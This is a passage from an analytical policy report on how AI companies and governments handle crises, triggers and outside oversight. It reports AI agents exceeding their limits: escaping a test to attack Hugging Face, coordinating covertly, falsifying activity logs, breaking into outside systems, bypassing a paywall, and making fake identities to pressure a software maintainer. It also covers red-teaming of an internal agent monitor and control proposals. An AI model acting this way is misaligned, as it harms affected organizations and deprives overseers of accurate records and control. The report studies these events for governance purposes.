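Outside reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic have become slightly more frequent. METR lists five reviews of work by either company in the eight months from October 2025 to May 2026, and five more in the six months from June to November 2026. The increase may partly reflect METR's own growth, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but the companies still had to give its staff access.

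### Models that broke into other systems

Both companies disclosed their own failures. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Several agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, according to a letter in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). METR later investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together. Its president described the incident to a Senate subcommittee and said policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

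OpenAI also let employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version OpenAI had used up to July 21, which was about a week after the Hugging Face attack ended. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

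Anthropic searched its own records and on July 30 disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September and explained what had gone wrong. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and Claude was attacking real systems. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

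The fourth incident shows how outside review can inform a company's leaders as well as the public. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million (about 2%) that looked suspicious. They found no other case as serious. For seven months the company's leaders did not know about a break-in by their own model, which can happen even when nobody feels threatened.

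Other incidents did not depend on the same mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) in the British institute's tests. Bot Mutiny reports that the model created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic also confirmed that during an internal statistics project, Claude had bypassed a paywall without being asked, in order to get vote counts from the state of Georgia.

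The disclosures are less voluntary than they look, since the victim of a break-in may discover it and tell the press. But Anthropic also admitted to problems that outsiders were unlikely to find. Its *Risk Report* (2026), the public version of the August document, covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists disclosures including that Anthropic trained on misaligned behavior by mistake and left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

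### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI has also published information about automated research, a subject on which Anthropic redacted a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) argued that the public needs to know how AI is driving research inside companies, because reports about incidents and safeguards are not enough for democratic control. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

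A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users ran up computing bills of up to $23,000 a day.

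Anthropic chose what to measure, and good results help it sell its coding agents. Still, the figures include a 75% failure rate on an important kind of work, and outsiders can use them to follow changes over time. They also reveal less than the material Anthropic withheld would, because a rival can't learn how to match a success rate just by knowing it.

### Fear or commercial secrecy?

Commercial secrecy and threat-rigidity make different predictions about some kinds of information.

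| Information | Prediction from commercial secrecy | Prediction from threat-rigidity | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research methods | The company hides them from rivals but may show reviewers in confidence. | The company shows reviewers less, especially after they criticize it. | Anthropic showed METR more but dropped the check on computing power. |
| Failures of little use to rivals | The company may publish them. | Bad news stops reaching leaders, and the company resists outside investigation. | Both companies disclosed breaches and gave METR access, but Anthropic left examples about its monitoring out of its public report. |

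The record fits commercial secrecy better, but even the monitoring examples are ambiguous, because a detailed account of gaps in monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid detection.

It is also hard to tell whether companies became more closed because the threat grew. As AI does more of the research, leaders have more to fear, but the details of that research also become more valuable to rivals, and either change would lead to more redactions. The breaches are a cleaner test because they were alarming but did not make research secrets more valuable. The companies responded by disclosing more. But the companies could blame their own AI models and tests, and the 1981 model predicts that control loosens when a group blames itself. So the breaches are evidence against the claim that any threat makes a company closed, but not against the 1981 model.

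Anthropic's leaders have also made proposals that don't fit the familiar playbook. According to White's letter, chief executive Dario Amodei called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and later proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. On November 30, David Reed, a British member of Parliament, asked the government about a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister's answer did not address whether Anthropic had made such a decision. If Anthropic did hold back a model for safety while its rivals kept going, that would be much better evidence against the familiar-playbook prediction than any speech.

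This evidence comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave outsiders access. METR names only five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments, and a company that had closed completely would leave much less to study. Even at Anthropic and OpenAI, the public doesn't know who proposed the redactions, whether safety staff objected to any decision, or how many people the chief executives consulted.

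Outsiders know more about the 2023 crisis because people later had to answer questions about it. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and described a 52-page memo about Altman that he had sent to the independent directors before the dismissal. That was almost two years after the crisis, which would be far too late to correct a mistake in a fast takeoff.

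## Whether plans and triggers made in advance would hold

Leaders under threat fall back on the responses they have learned best, so one way to prevent rigidity is to teach them better responses beforehand. Officials who have practiced isolating a data center without cutting off hospitals have an option they would struggle to invent during an attack. Preparation can also move a hard decision to a calmer time. A company that decides in June what to do if AI doubles the speed of its research won't have to start debating the question in December, with a rival close behind.

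A written plan isn't enough to get these benefits, because people have to practice a response before they will fall back on it, and a company can drop a promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

### Four ways to prepare

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated capability or event is observed. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards if its model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The developer tests its own models, decides whether one has crossed the threshold and acts on its own authority. Nobody has to predict when a model will cross it, which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) counts as an advantage. But the paper also points out that thresholds differ between developers and that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

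Their own proposal, from August 2026, is for governments. Capability-based planning is an established method in defense, and they adapt it to AI in three steps:

1. Planners collect scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They choose for variety, not likelihood. Three yes-or-no questions about each kind, such as whether anyone intended the harm, give eight combinations to fill (2³).
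2. They rate each government capability against each scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether the response would fail without it, how well it would work and what damage it would do.
3. They choose a decision rule, such as "helps without backfiring", and see which capabilities pass it in the most scenarios.

Mengesha and colleagues sort AI failures by remedy, rather than by cause or harm as incident databases usually do, because officials can work out what a response requires without knowing how likely the crisis is. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, someone would have to detect it, one agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to have the computers shut down. Those needs would be much the same whether a spy, a careless engineer or the model itself had caused the escape. The players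 in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise could have used a list of such needs to start on the remedies that every theory of the attack required, but it would not have helped them decide how to treat China.

Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, so the numbers are only illustrative. Mobilizing institutions was useful in the widest range of scenarios but decisive in only 4% of them, compared with 32% for cutting off AI systems already in use. A government that prepared only the broadly useful measures might therefore be well coordinated but still unable to stop the crisis. The researchers also acknowledge that their method covers what a government should have ready but doesn't set triggers for using it.

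Contingency plans start from a particular crisis. In October 2025, RAND researchers outlined one for loss of control of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which draws on a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol, suggests that defense and intelligence agencies write such plans and test them in war games. Officials would watch for milestones, such as AI automating much of research and development. A new hub, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, would combine intelligence and coordinate agencies without controlling AI development. Participants considered this planning worth doing whatever happens.

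Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate later. They would protect whistleblowers, expand government testing, keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies, and require companies to report safety information confidentially. They consider the burden small. An abandoned Biden-era reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

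Some of the proposed rules would take effect only when a trigger occurred, and agencies would keep the definitions up to date. California's vetoed SB 1047 shows why definitions need updating. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

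Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. Without these powers, a well-informed government might find a dangerous project but lack the authority to stop it. Getting that authority could take a long time, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

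| Approach | Who acts | On what signal | With what authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | The developer's leaders | A model crosses a stated threshold | The company's control over its own models |
| Capability-based planning | A lead agency for each kind of crisis | Left open | Existing law, plus any missing powers that planners identify |
| Contingency plans and no-regret actions | Defense and intelligence agencies, perhaps through a hub | Signposts agreed in advance | Mostly existing powers |
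| Radical optionality | Legislators now, agencies later | Company reports, whistleblowers and conditional rules | New powers to gather information, but no wider emergency powers |

### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose Congress has created the coordination hub, and its director can demand research data from the largest developers and bar one of them from expanding its internal deployment of AI for up to 30 days. The second power goes further than Winter and Bullock's proposals.

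The signal is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines as two years of normal progress in one year. If training compute and algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled rate produces an 81-fold gain (9²). A director who waited a year to be sure of the doubling would lose that year to respond. After three months, the gain would be threefold (81^(1/4)) instead of 1.7-fold (9^(1/4)), a difference large enough to notice but easier to confuse with chance variation.

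Suppose a real doubling happens in one quarter out of five, and the test detects 80% of these but gives a false alarm in 10% of the other quarters. After one alarm, the chance that the speed-up is real is 67% (0.16 ÷ 0.24). If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also gives an alarm, the chance rises to 94% (0.128 ÷ 0.136). But requiring both tests would miss 36% of real doublings, compared with 20% for one test. The director therefore takes small, reversible steps after one alarm and gives the disruptive order only after two.

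| Day | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A company reports a threefold gain in three months. | The company's chief executive, who must report it within a day |
| 2 | Outside testers start work, the expert reserve convenes, and the president and congressional leaders get a warning. | The director |
| 10 | A second test confirms the speed-up. The director has three prepared options: keep watching, cap internal deployment, or cap it and ask Congress for a longer stop. | The director, after hearing from the company and the testers |
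| 11 | The director caps internal deployment but exempts security and safety work. | The director, using the 30-day power |
| 25 | The company submits a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. | The company's board |
| 41 | The cap ends unless the director presents new evidence for renewing it. | The director and the leaders of a congressional committee |

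If the safety case relies on activity logs that the company's AI could have altered, the director has a specific reason to renew the cap and can ask for logs from a separate system. If the second test had found nothing, the director would have stood down on day 10, after spending some money and the testers' time.

The expiry date forces the director to review the decision, which a rigid leader would prefer not to do. It also gives the company a reason to stall until the cap expires, so the law should pause the countdown whenever the company withholds data.

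### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's policy contains the closest real counterpart to this alarm. Its threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is the doubling, if automation plausibly explains much of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can act on either an observed or an expected doubling.

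At the threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and search harder for ways around its own safeguards. It also wants an "eyes on everything" system to log all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and troubling behavior by people or models. Leaders would then see more of what was happening inside the company, which would counter the restriction of information. But employees who know an AI is watching for disloyal insiders may be less willing to warn anyone outside.

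The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' AI is dangerous anyway.

The threshold became relevant while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had happened in the past. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall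 rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

After that, Anthropic mostly did more assessment. It said that it was still studying the data and "evaluating the implications", and that it would publish further reports. It did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

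Acting on a forecast allows an earlier response than waiting for benchmark results, which arrive after the research that produced them. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, so readers learned of the decision without seeing much of the evidence for it.

The forecast also exposed a gap in the policy's deadlines. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. It isn't clear that a determination about models that don't exist yet would trigger this deadline. The regular risk reports come every three to six months, and if progress were twice as fast, AI would advance as much in six months as it normally does in a year.

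None of this broke a promise, because Anthropic had not promised to stop at the threshold. An earlier version of the policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. At this threshold, the stricter measures include defenses against the best-resourced states and limits on misuse by insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

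Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. With several companies close together, the second condition will rarely hold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the October prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless its AI can improve itself. On that reading, the company's business plan depends on the same self-improvement that should trigger caution.

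*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends the rewrite in part. It concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The paper's defense of Anthropic's candor is fair, but the paper also concedes that the original trigger would not have held under competition.

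A visible accident seems to have had a stronger effect on OpenAI. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He described the breach as the first he had felt "viscerally", which suggests the pause was more a reaction than a planned step. One example from each company isn't enough to establish a rule, but a trigger that depends on a forecast may need a mandatory action attached to it, because a forecast alone won't alarm people enough to make them act.

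### A limit that rivals would share

If competition weakens triggers, rivals could agree on a shared one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a proposal that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made on November 30, 2026. They proposed that AI companies set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

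Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It equals one divided by the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives the right words a probability of 25% scores 4, and one that gives them 50% scores 2, so lower is better. Calculating it takes little compute, and companies can use it to compare models on the same text.

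Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company could use it to make a model much better at research, and therefore more dangerous, while staying under the limit because the model had not become better at predicting text.

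These objections apply to using perplexity as the only trigger, not to having a shared limit. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of research ability or the measured pace of progress. Each extra measure would make the limit harder to game, but would also give companies more to argue about when one of them crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations.

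The proposal also leaves open who would judge the safeguards. If each company judged its own, the agreement would have the same weakness as Anthropic's policy. If a government did, it would need the staff and information that Winter and Bullock want it to acquire now.

### What the companies are rehearsing

Practice changes what leaders do under pressure more than written plans do, so it matters what companies rehearse. In October 2026, Curi reported for Axios that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that shut down banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

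The planning concentrated on the public and political revolt that would follow a disaster. Executives assumed Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI. The work therefore focused mainly on educating members of Congress, in the hope of shaping the laws they would turn to afterward. Anthropic declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable.

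Better-informed legislators could prevent a panicked law, and in a crisis they may listen sooner to a company that has already explained its technology to them. But if executives mostly practice persuading Congress and their own model then causes the disaster, their most familiar response would be to defend the company when they should be finding out what the model was doing. The companies may also run technical drills that Axios did not hear about. A useful drill would make the chief executive decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to switch off a profitable model, with the political team out of the room for the first hour.

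### A good plan for the wrong crisis

The main objection to all this preparation is that officials will fall back on a detailed plan for one crisis when they face a different one. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. British planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this made the response ineffective. In the United States, 12 of the government's 15 national planning scenarios from the mid-2000s concerned terrorism. Long after the threats had changed, the scenarios still shaped the list of capabilities that officials prepared.

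A plan can do more harm than an untrained habit because it has official approval. If things go wrong, officials can defend having followed the plan but are personally to blame for departing from it. Budgets, equipment and training also build up around the expected crisis.

A government could easily make this mistake with AI. Suppose a model has been deceiving its developers and starts behaving strangely. Officials suspect a foreign hacker, so they carry out the plan they have carefully rehearsed for the theft of a model. They quickly cut outside connections, cancel visitors' access and divide staff into small groups. They do all this well, but in the process they send away the outsiders most likely to notice the deception.

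Whether such a plan is still worth having depends partly on whether leaders would notice in time that it doesn't fit the crisis. Let *p* be the chance that the plan fits, *G* the benefit if it does, *L* the harm from following it in the wrong crisis, and *q* the chance that leaders fail to notice a mismatch in time. The plan does more good than harm if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*qL*. If it has a 30% chance of fitting and the benefit and harm are equal, it does more good than harm only if leaders would miss a mismatch less than 43% of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.7). If the harm is three times the benefit, the limit falls to 14%. Planners can lower *q* by making a mismatch easier to notice, though they can do little to make the future more predictable.

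However, leaders without a plan would reuse their approach to the last crisis rather than start with an open mind, and nobody would have examined whether that approach suits a fast takeoff. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a single detailed plan than to preparation in general.

Capability-based planning partly solves this problem by preparing capabilities that officials can combine in different ways. The power to disconnect a data center, for example, is useful after a theft, an escape or an accident. But the planners still choose the scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would choose differently. Their collection suits rapid AI progress better than slow progress. They recommend revisiting it whenever events pass agreed signposts, because a fixed collection would go out of date, as the American scenarios did.

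A requirement to revise plans can work during a crisis too. A plan could open with the assumptions behind it and the observations that would prove them wrong. In the theft example, the first page might include an instruction for officials to look for evidence that anyone outside had connected to the model, and to stop following the plan if they found none within 12 hours. One person would be assigned to check, and the plan would lapse unless its users renewed it.

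If a policy is easy to revise, its triggers may not hold, because the company can also weaken or remove them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A company could let staff improve a response at any time but require a delay of, say, 90 days before a trigger can be weakened. Leaders could then adapt to new facts but couldn't remove an obligation in the week it came due.

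In *From Threat-Rigidity to Flexibility* (2000), the management researchers Carole Barnett and Michael Pratt argued that leaders can deliberately start a crisis before an outside threat arrives, so that the organization learns new responses while it still has time and money to spare. This idea fits the 1981 model's prediction about groups that blame themselves for a threat.

An AI company could run a drill by telling its staff that the main model is unavailable for a week because its test results can't be trusted. Teams would have to find out how much they could do without it and which safety checks depended on it. The next drill would need a different cause and solution, because repeating the first would only teach staff a new habit.

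A company in a close race may refuse to give up a week of research for a staged crisis. Staff who discover that their leaders invented a danger may also doubt the next warning, so the company should announce that a drill will take place during the year and keep only the date and the problem secret. A drill that frightens people enough could cause the rigidity it is meant to prevent. An outside observer could check for this by counting how many people the leaders consulted and how many options they considered, then comparing those counts with the ones from the next drill.

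## Rules that could keep outside advice and dissent in the decision

A leader who has rehearsed a crisis can still exclude advisers when a real one begins. Several proposals would make that harder by giving outsiders, employees or other agencies a right to see information or a say in the decision. Most of those written for AI are untried. Some evidence supports older methods from foreign policy, aviation and surgery, but it comes from people who faced more familiar problems than a fast takeoff.

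### Publishing what internal models can do

Kokotajlo's remedy for secrecy is disclosure. In his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, he asks chief executives to promise publicly that they won't train AGI in secret. Voluntary commitments, regulations or executive orders would then hold each company to three rules:

1. Once its models reach a set score on certain benchmarks, the company publishes its best internal results on every capability of interest.
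2. It gives at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally, so that they can look for misalignment and work on fixing it.
3. It publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments. Employees may criticize it in public without getting approval first.

Each rule covers a gap in the others. Scores can show that a model is powerful but not that it is deceptive. Outside researchers might discover deception by testing the model. Employees may know about evidence that the company left out of its safety case.

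With 10,000 researchers, some kind of leak would be very likely, even at the lowest individual risk in the earlier calculation that weighed review against leaks. Even without the weights, they could learn something dangerous from a model, such as a weakness in a widely used code, and rivals could train their own models on its answers. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would find out some things sooner, but he expects leaders to exaggerate this drawback. He thinks China's spies will probably know most of it anyway, and that a safety case doesn't help anyone build AI faster.

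Disclosure takes little of a leader's time because the company doesn't have to wait for comments, but for the same reason disclosure can't stop a bad decision. In one encouraging case from 2026, Anthropic discovered a break-in by its own model only because staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Giving ten thousand researchers access might prompt more discoveries like that, although nobody has tried access on this scale.

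A company could abandon a voluntary commitment in an emergency, and a president could withdraw an executive order. A law would be harder to escape because a court could enforce it, but someone would first have to notice that the company had stopped reporting.

### Writing down who objected

A published safety case doesn't show whether anyone inside the company argued against it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a "decision register" to record such arguments. Before acting on an important decision, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The company would later add what happened.

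Suppose the head of research wants to let a new model run experiments without approval. An engineer objects that the model altered its own logs in a test, but the head of research goes ahead anyway. An independent supervisor could read the whole entry recording this decision. The public would see a summary that named the head of research and disclosed the objection, but only the supervisor would be given the engineer's name, to prevent retaliation. The company could keep the details secret if it stated why and for how long, but it could not hide that the entry exists.

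The register has to include early choices, such as which incidents to classify as minor, because hundreds of them together can make a release hard to stop. If serious harm followed a decision, reviewers would not judge it by its outcome alone, but would also ask whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing. If only outcomes counted, leaders might avoid any decision that could go wrong, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

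A frightened chief executive could still write "considered and rejected" beside every objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge. That number could also help test threat-rigidity. If equally good objections changed 20 of 100 decisions in a calm year but only five of 100 in a crisis, leaders had probably become less willing to listen.

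Each AI agent would have one entry with a named owner, a purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date, because writing an entry for everything it does would take too long. A separate system would record the agent's actions, because the agents in OpenAI's 2026 incident falsified their own activity logs.

The register would be valuable to a thief, since it would list a company's known weaknesses in one place. The register is also untested. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected 50 older mechanisms, from juries to flight recorders, but did not measure whether any improved decisions. Three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a stake in the idea.

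### Two clocks and someone who can stop them

Advice is useful only if it arrives before the decision. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but the company did not understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish two measurements so that others can see such delays. "Time to build" is the time from the start of a model's training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is the time an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents the team fixed in advance.

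For example, suppose a company trains a new model every 12 weeks and outsiders need eight weeks to check each one. If the company doubles its pace, it will train eight models in 48 weeks while the reviewers check six. A second team could clear the backlog, but each review would still end two weeks after the next model was ready, when the company could already have replaced the model under review.

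To prevent this, the company would publish a rule stating what reviewers must finish before it takes the next important step. If it had to complete each review before using the next model, it would get a new model every eight weeks instead of every six. That is a serious delay for a company with a rival close behind. The clocks also don't measure safety, because a long review can still be poor. A company could make its numbers look better by starting the building clock late or leaving hard questions out of the review.

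A company can publish a register and two clocks by itself, but it can also ignore them. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose a supervisor inside each company, who would have an employee's access and be paid from a fund that all the companies contribute to. The supervisor could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed environment. Concerns would go to a named executive, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman each promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, but neither offered them the power to stop anything.

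The supervisor's power would come from a contract, so a company could avoid an expensive halt to its work by withdrawing from the contract or moving the work to another country. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could discourage this by making supervision a condition of doing business. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that only a law would bind an unwilling company.

A legal power is useless if nobody dares to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor of AI developers who feared handing the lead to China might hesitate in the same way.

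### A board for a government project

If the government ran AI development, as Aschenbrenner wants, it would need a check on its own officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project. The technical team would present a safety case to the board before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it more permissions. The work could continue only if a supermajority agreed. If that meant four votes out of five, any two members could block it.

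The board would also set limits on automated research, including how much authority an AI system could have. Oversight would increase as AI accelerated the work. The board would judge only whether a step was technically safe, leaving elected leaders and diplomats to decide how to use the AI.

Some nuclear advisory bodies have had less power than the proposed board would. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their recommendations. Today the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five expert members, with no more than three from one political party. The Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. The proposed board would be more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for reactors.

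Junior staff could also get the work stopped. An employee who saw an imminent danger would tell a designated colleague, who would halt the training run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model couldn't persuade them to let the run continue. The employee might have to justify the halt to internal reviewers within an hour, and a credible concern would reach the board a few hours later. A saboteur could abuse this power, but only briefly. For less urgent disagreements, three people outside the employee's chain of command would hear the case, and a representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous.

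These rules would make the project easier to stop than to restart. The president alone could order a halt, but resuming would require a safety case and the board's approval. In an emergency, a president might want to go faster. The board's authority would come from Congress, so the president could not lawfully overrule it alone. But if the president chose the board's members, he or she could nominate loyal ones, and Congress might not learn of a violation inside a secret project.

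Consulting a board need not be slow. In 1959 the US government set up a system that sends urgent intelligence to all its intended recipients at once. In its first year, the system cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. This shows that officials can speed up a warning without shortening the list of people who receive it, though not that the recipients would decide well. The proposal as a whole rests on precedents and interviews with experts.

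### Dividing oversight

The government could also spread oversight across several bodies, so that no single leader could shut all of them out. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht makes this case both to people who worry about security and to people who worry about government power. He thinks the security risks are real and that governments will tighten their control of AI whatever critics say. He expects each scare to lead to new restrictions, only some of which officials later reverse. Classification then strengthens the intelligence agencies, because only they can see the evidence, which lets them argue that nobody else is qualified to decide.

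Leicht would divide power in three ways:

- **Among agencies.** Civilian agencies would keep a role alongside the intelligence agencies. An accident investigator, modeled on the one for transport, could demand evidence after an incident but not make rules.
- **Between branches of government.** Congress would pass at least a basic law soon. Leicht warns that laws written in a crisis often give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did after the attacks of September 11, 2001.
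- **Between government and outsiders.** Independent evaluators would grow quickly enough to become better at testing AI than the NSA, which would weaken the agency's claim to be the only competent judge.

Leicht admits that none of this is "government-proof" if officials are determined to take control. He relies on many officials not wanting the job of judging every new AI risk. In the summer of 2026 he cited the Commerce Department's testing center as a hopeful example of a civilian agency that had regained influence, but by November its officials were reporting informally to a White House office.

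A president can reassign an agency's staff more easily than Congress can repeal a law or a government can take over a private evaluator. Outside evaluators and legislation are therefore the more durable parts of the plan, although evaluators still depend on companies for access.

Dividing oversight takes time, and each body that sees the evidence adds people who could leak it. Agencies may also fight over control, as some did in the crises that 't Hart and colleagues studied. One solution is to let each of several bodies demand evidence but let only one order an emergency stop. Nobody has measured whether this would produce better decisions about AI.

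### Giving each option an advocate

Outsiders can have access to a leader and still lose the argument because they have less status, staff or information than their opponents. The political scientist Alexander George designed a method called multiple advocacy to address this problem. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he asks the leader to make sure that every serious option has an advocate, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and look for faults in the process before they affect the choice.

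Suppose a president must decide whether a company may keep using a model that might be deceiving its developers. One adviser argues for continuing, another for restricting the model and a third for shutting it down. The company's chief executive has hundreds of engineers, so the president lends analysts and test data to the researcher who wants a shutdown. Someone with no preferred outcome runs the meeting and watches for quick agreement and for "straw man" options, which officials include only to make their favorite look better.

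Hearing three advocates for 20 minutes each would take an hour. Even a leader with 18 days for an inquiry that once took a year could spare that hour, though preparing the arguments would take longer. George accepted that the method would be harder to use in crises with little time, but he thought such crises made it more important.

Some evidence suggests that the way leaders decide affects the result. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, looked for seven symptoms of poor decision-making in how American presidents handled 19 crises. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for US interests and were more likely to increase international conflict, according to outside experts. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, found serious problems with the study, mainly its incomplete sources on the Cuban missile crisis. *Antecedents of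 groupthink* (1996) built on the same 19 crises and linked errors to five conditions, including a lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedures. Multiple advocacy would supply impartial leadership and methodical procedures, but this evidence for it depends partly on the disputed cases.

*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with 21 experts judging the outcomes. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to the outcomes. Stress and time pressure had very little effect on the outcomes or on how well groups processed information. This is encouraging for anyone writing rules, because a leader can change a group's structure more easily than a deadline. It is also evidence against the threat-rigidity prediction that pressure itself restricts information.

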